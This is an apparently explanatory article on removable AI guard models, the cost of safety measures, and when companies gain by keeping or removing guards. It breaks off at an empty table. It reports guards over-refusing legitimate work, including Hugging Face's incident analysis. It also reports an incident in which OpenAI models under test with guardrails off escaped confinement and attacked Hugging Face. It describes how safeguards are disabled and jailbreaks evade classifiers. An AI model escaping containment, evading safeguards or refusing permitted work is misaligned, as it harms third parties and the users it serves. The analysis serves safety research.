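# Removable AI safeguards and the incentive to keep them

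## What a detachable safeguard is and why its cost matters

A detachable safeguard is a protection that runs beside an AI model and that someone can switch off without changing the model. A typical example is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a model's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. Another is the prompt a coding assistant shows to ask for permission before it runs a command. Companies use these safeguards because a model's training does not stop every harmful answer, and because adding a second program is easier than retraining a large model. Whether companies keep using them depends on what the safeguards cost, who bears that cost and who benefits from the protection.

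### One request, with and without guards

Suppose a company runs a chat service on Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from Meta, meaning that anyone may download and run their trained parameters. The company protects the service with Llama Guard 4, a guard model that Meta provides as a separate download. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes two checks. When a user types in a question, the company's software first places it in a template that lists categories of unsafe content (fourteen by default) and runs the guard on it. The guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories that apply. If the question passes, the software sends it to Llama 4, which writes an answer. The software then runs the guard again on the question and answer together, since the question gives context for judging the answer. The user gets the answer if it passes, or a refusal if either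 check fails.

The input check saves computing because a blocked question never reaches the larger model. The output check has more information because it can examine the model's answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt that a guard wrongly passes at the input check but correctly flags at the output check.

Guards vary widely in size. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor, while the guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is built on a 0.8-billion-parameter model and scores an answer as the main model writes it. Its predecessor read the whole text and then generated a label, which would take a lot of computation to repeat at every word. The new version computes a probability instead, so one pass over the answer gives a verdict at each point in it.

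If both guards are removed, the question goes straight to Llama 4 and the answer comes straight back. The main model does not change. A user with an ordinary question gets the same answer slightly sooner, and the company no longer pays for the guards' computing. Some users also no longer face the guards' false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request or action. Protection is lost only for the small share of requests that the guards would have rightly stopped. Llama 4 may still refuse some of these because of its own training, but it will answer others.

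### Safeguards inside the model

That remaining protection is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters" and treats external monitoring and control as a second line of defence. The main way to build them in is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those they rated well. The resulting safeguards are part of every copy of the model, and no setting turns them off.

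Changing a model's weights to make it refuse harmful requests can also change how well it does other tasks. The experiments in *Safety Tax* (2025) used reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Training for reasoning had weakened the models' safety. Further safety training restored it, but reasoning accuracy fell on three benchmarks. The training data that restored the most safety also lowered accuracy the most.

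*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) puts this cost in a formula. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the weights before safety training and $\theta$ for the weights afterwards, and let $J_r$ measure reasoning performance. The change is then

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0).$$

If $\Delta_r$ is negative, its size is the tax; otherwise the tax is zero. A guard model does not change the main model's weights, so $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$ and the tax is zero by this definition, whatever the guard does. But the definition covers only the main model and leaves out false refusals, delay and the computing that the guard uses. The comparison is also changing. *SAVeR$^2$* aims to provide a training method that improves safety without reducing general ability. If such methods work widely, a guard model's zero tax will be less of an advantage.

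Training-based safeguards are costly to update once a model is in service, as *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out, while a guard is a smaller, separate model that a third party can supply and replace. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) also argues for separate safeguards on safety grounds. Training alone puts no independent barrier between a model's decision and a robot's movement, it argues, so nothing else can stop the action when a well-trained model meets a new hazard.

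Trained-in safeguards can also be removed, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They expect that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and they see the practical aim as making this onerous. The two designs therefore differ largely in removal cost, meaning the one-off effort, legal risk or loss of service that comes with taking a safeguard away. Removing a guard that runs beside a downloaded model takes almost no effort, and removing refusal training takes more. Removal may be harder still where the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), because the model then has less harmful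 knowledge to uncover. That filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

### The safety tax

The extra cost of a safer system over an equally capable one without the safeguard is usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax. The researcher Paul Christiano used the idea in a talk in August 2019. He compared an AI system that robustly tries to do what one wants with one that is simply competent, and described the tax as the cost of insisting on the first. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry quotes the passage and notes that Christiano credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post in which Christiano shared the slides, the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety".

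Much of the alignment tax is not money. The LessWrong page on the term, from a forum where researchers discuss these questions, includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance in the tax. It also describes two responses that Christiano distinguished. One is for companies and governments to become willing to accept the tax. The other is to reduce it until developers would accept it anyway, and detachable safeguards belong mostly to this second response.

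Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in the 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples are about training, but each kind has a counterpart in a guard model.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned system. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing a safer model needs to get back to its old score. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. With a guard model, the main model needs no extra computing to recover its score, but the product performs worse whenever the guard refuses a legitimate request, and the guard itself needs computing. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

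A development tax is the effort and expense of building the safeguard. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. For a traditional guard, the tax is the work of collecting and labelling thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text. A company that downloads a finished guard avoids most of this work, but not all of it. For instance, Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves developers to test their products in other languages.

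The last kind is a time-to-deployment tax, the delay before release. Leike estimated that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months and thought a similar process would take three by 2022. A guard adds this kind of delay when its owner changes its rules and must retrain it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models avoid the retraining because they take the written policy as input each time they run.

The development work and the delay it causes are mostly over by the time a product launches. The running cost, meaning the computing, delay and upkeep that a safeguard adds, continues for as long as the safeguard is on. Someone deciding whether to keep an installed safeguard would save only this running cost by removing it.

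### From affordable to adopted

The hopeful argument for detachable safeguards has four steps.

1. A separate safeguard leaves the main model's ability intact.
2. The safety tax is therefore low.
3. Because the tax is low, a company can pay it without losing customers to a competitor that does not.
4. Companies that can afford the safeguard adopt it and keep it.

The first step is nearly true by definition, and the second is an empirical question. Leike explains the reasoning behind the third in his post. Customers who care about some ability will move to a rival whose model does it better, and because they can easily switch between models sold online, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with conservative restrictions. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and saw wider adoption, although Leike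 cautioned that the products differed in other ways too.

Some current proposals have the same appeal. The nonprofit LawZero, co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. According to 80,000 Hours' introduction to a 2026 interview with Bengio, one near-term use is to "bolt" this predictor onto existing AI agents as an independent filter. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the filter as estimating whether another system's action may cause harm and, if so, blocking it. Companies would not have to rebuild their agents to use it.

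The objection starts from the same fact as the argument. A company can add a safeguard without changing the model, so it can also remove it without changing the model. Casper and colleagues consider input and output filters very valuable to release alongside open-weight models, but "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. They therefore leave such filters out of their list of technical problems specific to open-weight safety.

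The disagreement is about the fourth step. Leike argued that a high tax hinders adoption, which is plausible, but it does not follow that a low tax leads to adoption, because removing one reason to refuse a safeguard does not supply a reason to adopt it. According to the LessWrong page, if safety cost nothing, there would be no reason to deploy the unsafe system. But a safeguard always costs something, and a party that gets nothing in return has a reason to refuse even a small cost.

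A safeguard's private benefit is what the party deciding whether to keep it gains from it. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website has its own reasons to block obscene replies, which would embarrass it in front of customers. It has much less to gain from blocking advice on weapons, because the damage would probably fall on strangers. Third-party harm is damage to people other than the party making the decision. A safeguard can prevent a great deal of this harm while doing little for the party that pays for it.

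Saying that a developer will keep a safeguard is also a stronger claim than saying the developer will adopt it. A developer pays for refusal training once and cannot get the money back by undoing it. But a guard costs money on every request, so the developer can reconsider at any time whether it is worth having, for example when traffic rises or customers complain about false refusals.

### Who can remove a safeguard

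Five parties may be in a position to do so, and one organisation can fill several of these roles.

- The developer trains and releases the model. On its own service it controls the guards and can loosen them. When it releases the weights, it may leave the guards behind: OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that, in some contexts, businesses using these two open-weight models will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.
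- The host runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. If the model is open-weight, the host decides whether a guard stands in front of it.
- The deployer builds a model into a product or service, or runs it for its own use. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard leaves it to deployers to decide "how, if at all" to use the guard's conclusions.
- The end user has a choice only where the product offers one, as with permission prompts in coding assistants, or where the user runs the model at home. People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can do without its content filter.
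- The attacker wants the harmful output. With a downloaded model, an attacker can simply run it unguarded. On a service that someone else controls, the attacker has no access to the switch and has to get past the guard while it is on.

Incentives matter for the first four because they don't particularly want harmful output. They weigh the safeguard's running cost and false refusals against what it does for them, so a cheaper guard, a contract or the prospect of a lawsuit can change whether they keep it. A determined attacker would remove the guard even if it cost nothing to run. Only a guard that is harder to remove, or a model that lacks the dangerous ability, makes a difference in that case.

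The choices of the other four still matter. Many people who might misuse a model will not go to the trouble of setting up their own copy, but they would not need to if a popular host removed its safeguard.

A detachable safeguard is easy to remove, but it is also easy to put back, which people who raise the objection tend to overlook. After an accident, or when a new law takes effect, a host can reconnect a guard without waiting for a new model. OpenAI already adjusts protection in this way on its own services. It often launches a model under strict policies and revises them as it learns more about the risks. It can give its guard a new policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

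Putting a safeguard back requires control over the running model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. If an accident showed that this model needed a safeguard, each person or company running a copy would have to install one.

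## What a guard model costs and when removing it pays

The hopeful argument for detachable safeguards holds only if the safety tax is low. For a company that downloads a finished guard model, most of that tax is the running cost and the false refusals. Developers have cut the running cost sharply since 2024. False refusals are harder to reduce, because a guard that blocks fewer harmless requests usually misses more harmful ones.

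### Size, delay and price

A guard takes up memory for as long as it is loaded. The full-size Llama Guard 3, from the generation before Llama Guard 4, has 8 billion parameters and fills 14.9 gigabytes. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a compressed version from Meta that fills about 0.44 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary Android phone. The researchers started from a smaller model, removed a quarter of its layers, stored most of the remaining weights in 4 bits instead of 16, and trained the result to imitate a larger guard. They also reduced the number of word pieces the model can output from about 128,000 to 20, since a guard only has to write "safe", "unsafe" and some category codes.

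On the phone, the small guard took up to 2.5 seconds to start responding, and it made more mistakes than the full-size guard. It wrongly flagged 8.4% of safe texts in English, compared with 4.0% for the full-size guard, and 13.5% in German, compared with 3.2%.

On a server the delay is much shorter. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports delays of 50 to 90 milliseconds for guards of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Users don't experience all of this delay. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, notes that a product can often run the input check before or alongside the main model's work. The output check's delay is harder to hide, because the product may have to hold back text until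 the guard has checked it.

A company that doesn't want to run its own guard can rent one. AI Viewer's *Meta* page listed Llama Guard 4 at $0.18 per million input tokens (word pieces) in April 2026. At that price, checking a request of about 1,100 tokens costs about $0.0002, or one dollar for 5,000 requests. That is a tiny expense for a hobbyist but a noticeable one for a service with millions of users. Artificial Analysis calls a guard "a tax on every request", since it adds no feature users asked for.

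### Accuracy

Two numbers describe a guard's accuracy. Recall is the share of unsafe texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe texts it flags. If the product blocks whatever the guard flags, each false positive becomes a false refusal.

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guards on 79,331 texts, of which 54.7% counted as unsafe. They report recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that were unsafe). Together with the share of unsafe texts in the test set, those two figures determine the false positive rate. The table gives both for six of the guards.

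| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 46% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 7% |

The false positive rates are approximate, and a chart in the same paper implies higher ones for several guards, including about 27% for Llama Guard 4. Even so, the guards that caught more also blocked more safe text, and larger guards were no better at detection.

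A company can also make a single guard stricter or more lenient. Qwen Guard sorts texts into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the company chooses whether to treat controversial texts as safe or unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted them as unsafe. If they had counted these texts as safe, the guard's recall would have dropped from 84% to 47%, and its false positive rate, by the same calculation, from 46% to about 7%. The guard would have cost the same to run either way.

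Llama Guard 4 does better in Meta's own tests, whose results NVIDIA reproduces. When it checked answers in English, it had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%. In seven other languages, recall fell to 43% and the false positive rate to 3%. Part of the gap between 69% and the 33% that Harsh and colleagues found is probably because their test counts profanity and harassment as unsafe, while Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories include neither. In their test, it caught 81% of the violence but only 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment. The guard would therefore be a poor choice for a company that wants to block swearing, but it would work much better than the overall figure suggests for one worried about violent crime.

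Artificial Analysis tested its guards on 7,232 prompts from three public collections and reported missed harm separately from wrongly blocked text. It advises companies to "lean toward whichever error is cheaper for your product". It suggests that a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses, while a clinical tool should accept more false alarms. This is sensible advice for a company choosing a guard, but it considers only how errors affect the product.

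### How Anthropic cut the computing cost

The best-documented reduction in running cost comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic trains its guards, called constitutional classifiers, on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. They are meant mainly to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in tests, the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

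The 2025 paper presented these costs as acceptable. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The old version checked questions and answers separately, and attackers had learned to get answers that looked harmless without the question. The researchers first replaced it with a guard that read both together, which was harder to fool but used 50% more computing power.

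They recovered the money with a two-stage design. A cheap guard screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate and expensive guard, which makes the final decision. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$ of the traffic, the expected cost per request is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

In Anthropic's version, the first guard cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If $c_2$ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the second guard on everything. Although each of its checks costs less, the first guard accounts for 77% of this total because it runs on every request. Any further saving therefore had to come mostly from the first guard.

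Anthropic next replaced the first guard with a probe, a small formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The cost $c_1$ is then close to zero. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, so the formula gives a total of about 0.055. This is an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with this system would take roughly 1% extra computing.

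The two-stage design also makes false alarms by the first guard less of a problem. If a single guard wrongly flags a question, the user gets a refusal. With two guards, the user usually gets an answer after a second check, and Anthropic pays a little more for computing. The first guard can therefore be oversensitive without annoying many people. Missing a harmful exchange is worse, because the stronger guard may never check it. Anthropic's final version limits this risk by running the probe throughout the answer, so an exchange that looks innocent at the start can still trigger the second check later.

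The 1% figure is for a guard that covers a few weapons-related subjects and runs next to a very large model, so not every company can match it. A guard that covered more subjects would pass on more traffic, and the same guard next to a small model would be a larger share of the bill. Only someone who runs the main model can use a probe, because a customer who rents access cannot see the model's internal numbers. Some newer safeguards are also expensive. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all tool-using work by customers' copies of its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, and says this takes significant computing.

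The new design used over 96% less computing than the older type of system, but it reduced false refusals by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.073% on production traffic when they ran the older type of system again. Anthropic describes a drop of 87% because it starts from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The final step cut computing to an eighth but raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

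### Test sets and real traffic

A false positive rate of 46% or even 11% would make a guard unusable in most products. Suppose one in a thousand requests to a chat service is harmful, and the service's guard has 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate. Out of a million requests, the guard would block 690 harmful ones and almost 110,000 safe ones. But a false positive rate from a test set doesn't carry over to a live service, because it depends on which safe texts the testers chose.

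Test designers often choose difficult safe prompts. XSTest, one of the collections that Artificial Analysis used, contains 250 safe prompts with words that usually appear in dangerous requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* tested ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, set to wrongly flag 1% of safe prompts. It caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the safe prompts were ordinary, but 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest, because it had to be made much less sensitive to stay at 1%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) calls the result on another collection of difficult safe prompts "a worst case and never a deployment rate".

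The safe texts that Harsh and colleagues used are difficult for a different reason. They all come from one collection in which software scored each text for toxicity, and every text that scored 0.5 or less counted as safe. Their figures imply that about four-fifths of these texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Unlike most messages to a shopping assistant, many of these texts were borderline, and a person might well have agreed with a guard that flagged them.

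Anthropic tuned three of its guards to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The guards refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic, so even a test on ordinary conversations gave a rate up to nearly three times as high as the real one.

An average block rate can also understate how often some users are blocked. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate was far higher for users asking about biology because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost the whole subject, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found in a test that even "What is protein?" triggered the guard. Blocked users got an answer from a less capable model. In August, Anthropic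 retrained the guard on more detailed rules, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. A company that wants to know what false refusals cost it therefore has to measure its own traffic and look separately at its most valuable users.

### A false refusal during a cyberattack

Some false refusals do far more harm than briefly annoying the user. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models. Its requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' guards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

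The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen passwords and other attack data within the company.

The refusals were probably mistakes by the providers' own standards. Hugging Face did not name the models it had tried, but Anthropic, for example, lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that Fable 5's guard should allow. Anthropic says it also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, to be more certain of stopping the dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

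Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His business depends on open models, so this view is not surprising. The company is more cautious in its disclosure, where it says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. SANS, a security training organisation, now gives similar advice.

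Hugging Face could not remove the commercial guards, but it could leave, and losing customers is part of what false refusals cost a provider. The case also suggests that the first to leave will be customers with the technical skill and computers to run a large open-weight model. These customers tend to be large or specialised, and they are also likely to send the unusual requests that guards wrongly refuse.

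### When removal pays

A simple rule brings these costs together. Suppose that a company already has a guard in place and expects to run its service for another $T$ months. Each month the guard has a running cost of $c$ and costs the company $f$ in false refusals, but brings it a private benefit of $b$, for instance by preventing embarrassing answers. Removing the guard has a one-off cost of $R$. Over the whole period, removal saves $T(c + f)$ and gives up $Tb$, so it pays if

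$$T(c + f - b) > R.$$

If $b$ is at least as large as $c + f$, the left side is zero or negative, and the company should keep the guard however easy it is to remove. Otherwise, removal pays for itself after $R/(c + f - b)$ months.

The following example uses invented but plausible numbers. A service handles 10 million requests a month and pays $0.0002 to check each one, for a total of $2,000. The guard wrongly refuses 0.5% of requests, or 50,000, and the company loses one cent of profit on each, which costs it another $500. Removing the guard takes $100 of an engineer's time. The company gets nothing from the guard, so $b$ is zero.

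| Guard | Running cost per month | False refusals per month | Total per month | Removal repays itself in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 | about 1 day |
| Ten times cheaper to run | $200 | $500 | $700 | about 4 days |
| Free to run | $0 | $500 | $500 | 6 days |
| Ten times cheaper, with 0.05% false refusals | $200 | $50 | $250 | 12 days |

Making the guard ten times cheaper to run is a large technical achievement, but it delays the point at which removal pays by only three days. Removal pays within a week even if the guard is free to run. Whatever the exact numbers, removal eventually pays as long as $b$ is zero and the guard costs the company anything, and a lower cost only delays that point.

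In the example, false refusals account for a fifth of the monthly cost at first, but more than two-thirds once the guard is ten times cheaper to run. One cent per refusal may also be too low an estimate. If one false refusal in a hundred also drove away a customer worth $5 in profit, $f$ would rise by $2,500 a month, which is more than the original guard's running cost. A company that wants its customers to keep a guard switched on may therefore achieve more by making it more accurate than by making it faster.

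Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 suggest another way to lower $f$. When the guard triggers, a weaker model answers, so the user gets something useful instead of a refusal. Anthropic's August update reduced how often this happens. A company can therefore adjust an annoying guard instead of keeping it unchanged or removing it, although a careless adjustment may let through requests the guard was meant to stop.

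### Whose losses count

The rule leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the guard in the example prevents an average of $50,000 a month in damage to strangers. Removing it would be a terrible decision for society, but the company would still come out $700 a month ahead with the cheaper guard. The harm affects the company's decision only if the company bears some of it through a lawsuit, a fine or a loss of reputation, which adds to $b$. Staff who care about strangers may also keep a guard that loses money, but the company's accounts don't include that concern.

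The July attack is an example of such harm. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the attackers were two OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off their guardrails for the test and confined them to a closed environment, but they broke out and attacked Hugging Face to find the test answers. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the guardrails, because it can learn little about how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. Hugging Face had no say in that choice and, according to SANS, had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

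Safeguards that protect the company running them should therefore last longer than safeguards that protect strangers. Llama Guard 4 provides both kinds of protection. Its categories include defamation and intellectual property, where the company might face a lawsuit, and weapons capable of mass casualties. A company that keeps the guard to avoid lawsuits gets the weapons check at almost no extra running cost, because the same pass over the text covers every category. The protection for strangers may then survive too, although the company has a reason to drop the weapons category if that category alone causes many false refusals.

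For a developer, $b$ can be very large. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak in its cybersecurity guard. Anthropic stood to lose its market if the guard looked weak, so it made sense to accept a wide safety margin and many complaints. A small company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no comparable sum at stake, so the same guard could be a waste of money there.

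### How long inertia lasts

Many companies keep whatever came with their software because no one gets round to changing it. In the rule, this inertia is part of $R$, which includes the time needed to notice the cost, decide what to do and test the result. Inertia keeps a guard in place only while $R$ is large compared with what removal would save.

Whether removal pays depends heavily on the size of the service. At 10,000 requests a month, the guard in the example costs $2.50 a month, and removing it would take 40 months to recover the cost of the engineer's time, so most companies would leave it in place. Over one year, removal pays only for services with more than about 33,000 requests a month. If the guard becomes ten times cheaper to run, that threshold rises to about 119,000.

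So low cost helps safeguards last, but mainly in small services. A host that handles billions of requests is far above either threshold and can spread the engineer's time over all those requests. If $b$ is small, the largest services are the most likely to remove a guard, and they also reach the most people. However, larger services may have more reputation to lose, in which case $b$ grows with size too.

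Inertia also discourages companies from putting a guard back. Let $I$ be the one-off cost of installing one. Installation pays only if $T(b - c - f) > I$, which can never happen while $b$ is smaller than $c + f$. Two companies with identical costs and benefits may therefore behave differently for years because only one of them started with a guard. This gives a guard that is switched on by default an advantage, which lasts until someone has a reason to review its cost.

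Companies know less than the rule requires. They see the running cost on a monthly invoice, but few know how many customers they lose to false refusals, and the benefit of preventing a rare disaster may not be visible until the disaster happens. A manager under pressure to cut costs could easily underestimate $b$ and remove a guard that was worth keeping. Managers could also make the opposite error and keep a poor guard because no one wants to be responsible for removing it.

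### Concentrating the tax on risky tasks

One proposal would use very expensive safeguards, but only on the less than 1% of tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic. These tasks might go to a slower, more thoroughly tested AI agent, for example. The argument that a high safety tax drives customers to rivals assumes the company pays the extra cost on every task. If it pays 100 times the normal price on 0.1% of tasks, its total bill rises by only about 10%.

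This is the two-stage formula again, with a small $p$ and a very large $c_2$. The result depends heavily on $p$. At the same hundredfold price, treating 1% of tasks this way would double the bill. The company must also find the risky tasks, and sorting mistakes are expensive. If 0.1% of tasks are dangerous and the sorter wrongly flags 1% of the others, the expensive treatment applies to about 1.1% of tasks, and the extra cost rises from 10% to about 110%. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a second check, over a hundred times the share that the system finally refuses. This works because the second check is cheap. At a hundredfold price, it would make the service more than six times as expensive. A company could add checks in between to narrow the selection, but each one might miss some dangerous cases.

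Sorting risky actions from safe ones is easier if a company arranges its work so that risky actions happen in only a few places. Many firms already do this with money by giving a few employees access to the bank account and making everyone else submit a request. A company could likewise require its AI agents to go through a single well-guarded system to alter an important database, so it would not need a classifier to guess which actions are dangerous.

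The decision rule supports the proposal for tasks like these. A failed database migration would hurt the company itself, so $b$ is high for the tasks the company spends the money on. The company may keep the safeguard even at a hundred times the normal price.

The incentive to keep a safeguard is weaker for tasks whose dangers fall on strangers, such as answering an unfamiliar customer's questions about viruses. Concentration lowers the total cost, but $b$ can still be close to zero, in which case removing the safeguard is still worthwhile. It may even become worthwhile sooner than removing an ordinary guard. A manager can easily notice a safeguard that adds 10% to a large service's bill, while Anthropic's guard adds about 1%. The false refusals also fall on a small group, biologists, who notice that their work is slower and more expensive and have good reason to take it elsewhere.

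## Guard models and filters in open-weight deployments

The rule for when removing a guard is worthwhile assumes that a company already has one. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually starts without a guard and has to decide whether to install one. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in 2022, was an early exception because it came with a filter switched on.

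### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion's filter was a separate check that ran after an image was made. It looked for explicit content, and the software censored any image it flagged. The filter played no part in making the image, so the generator worked just as well without it. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) considered the filter easy to disable because both the code and the weights were public.

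The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead removed explicit images from the training data. Training on the filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a collection designed to draw out inappropriate images. An automatic detector found 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of only about half. Some users also complained that the pictures had become worse.

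The researchers proposed editing the weights of the finished model. An image generator of this kind starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the user's description. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model predict the noise twice, once with the name of an unwanted concept such as "nudity" and once without it. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the concept pulls the picture. They then trained a second copy to move in the opposite direction, by giving it this prediction to imitate:

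$$n_{\text{target}} = n_0 - \eta\,(n_c - n_0)$$

Here $n_c$ is the noise the frozen copy predicts with the concept's name, $n_0$ is the noise it predicts without the name, and $\eta$ sets how strongly training pushes away from the concept. The edit took 1,000 small updates and used no new images.

An edited model has no filter to switch off. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that a user could not circumvent the edit even with access to the weights. That claim is too strong if Casper and colleagues are right that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, but retraining still takes more work than disabling a filter.

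The edit also had a side effect that a filter doesn't have. When the researchers changed the layers that shape an image regardless of the prompt, erasing Van Gogh's style also removed parts of it from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend this broad edit for nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and a narrower edit for artists' styles.

### How a guard reaches a deployer today

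Developers of open-weight language models generally offer a guard as a separate product. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, a deployer who wants to download Llama Guard 4 from Hugging Face must log in, give a full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and accept a licence. The deployer then needs a graphics processor to run the guard and code to send it each request and answer. Llama 4 works without the guard, so a deployer in a hurry can launch before deciding whether to add it.

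Customers who rent a hosted model don't need their own hardware, but they may still have to decide whether to add a guard. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page lists the guard as a separate model with its own price, and Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page lists the older Llama Guard 3 at $0.484 per million input tokens. These separate prices suggest that renting a chat model doesn't include the guard, though a host may also run some filter of its own.

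Cloudflare has made guards much easier to install for customers of its AI Gateway, a service that passes requests between an application and the models it uses. According to Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, a developer can turn on moderation in the settings with a few clicks, without writing code to call a guard. The developer chooses whether to check prompts, answers or both, and what kinds of content to look for. Installing or removing a guard therefore takes very little effort.

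Developers can also choose what happens to content the guard detects. Cloudflare's software can block it or only flag it. A service that only flags harmful answers pays to run a guard, but its users still receive those answers. Even an accurate count of installed guards would therefore overstate how many services protect their users.

One company's settings page is weak evidence of what other hosts do. Some may run a guard model by default, particularly if they sell to schools or hospitals, and others may leave safeguards to the customer.

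### What download counts show

Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, provides some evidence about how often people choose a guard. Its online library shows how many times users have downloaded, or "pulled", each model. Ollama listed these totals on 9 May 2026:

| Model | Type | Pulls |
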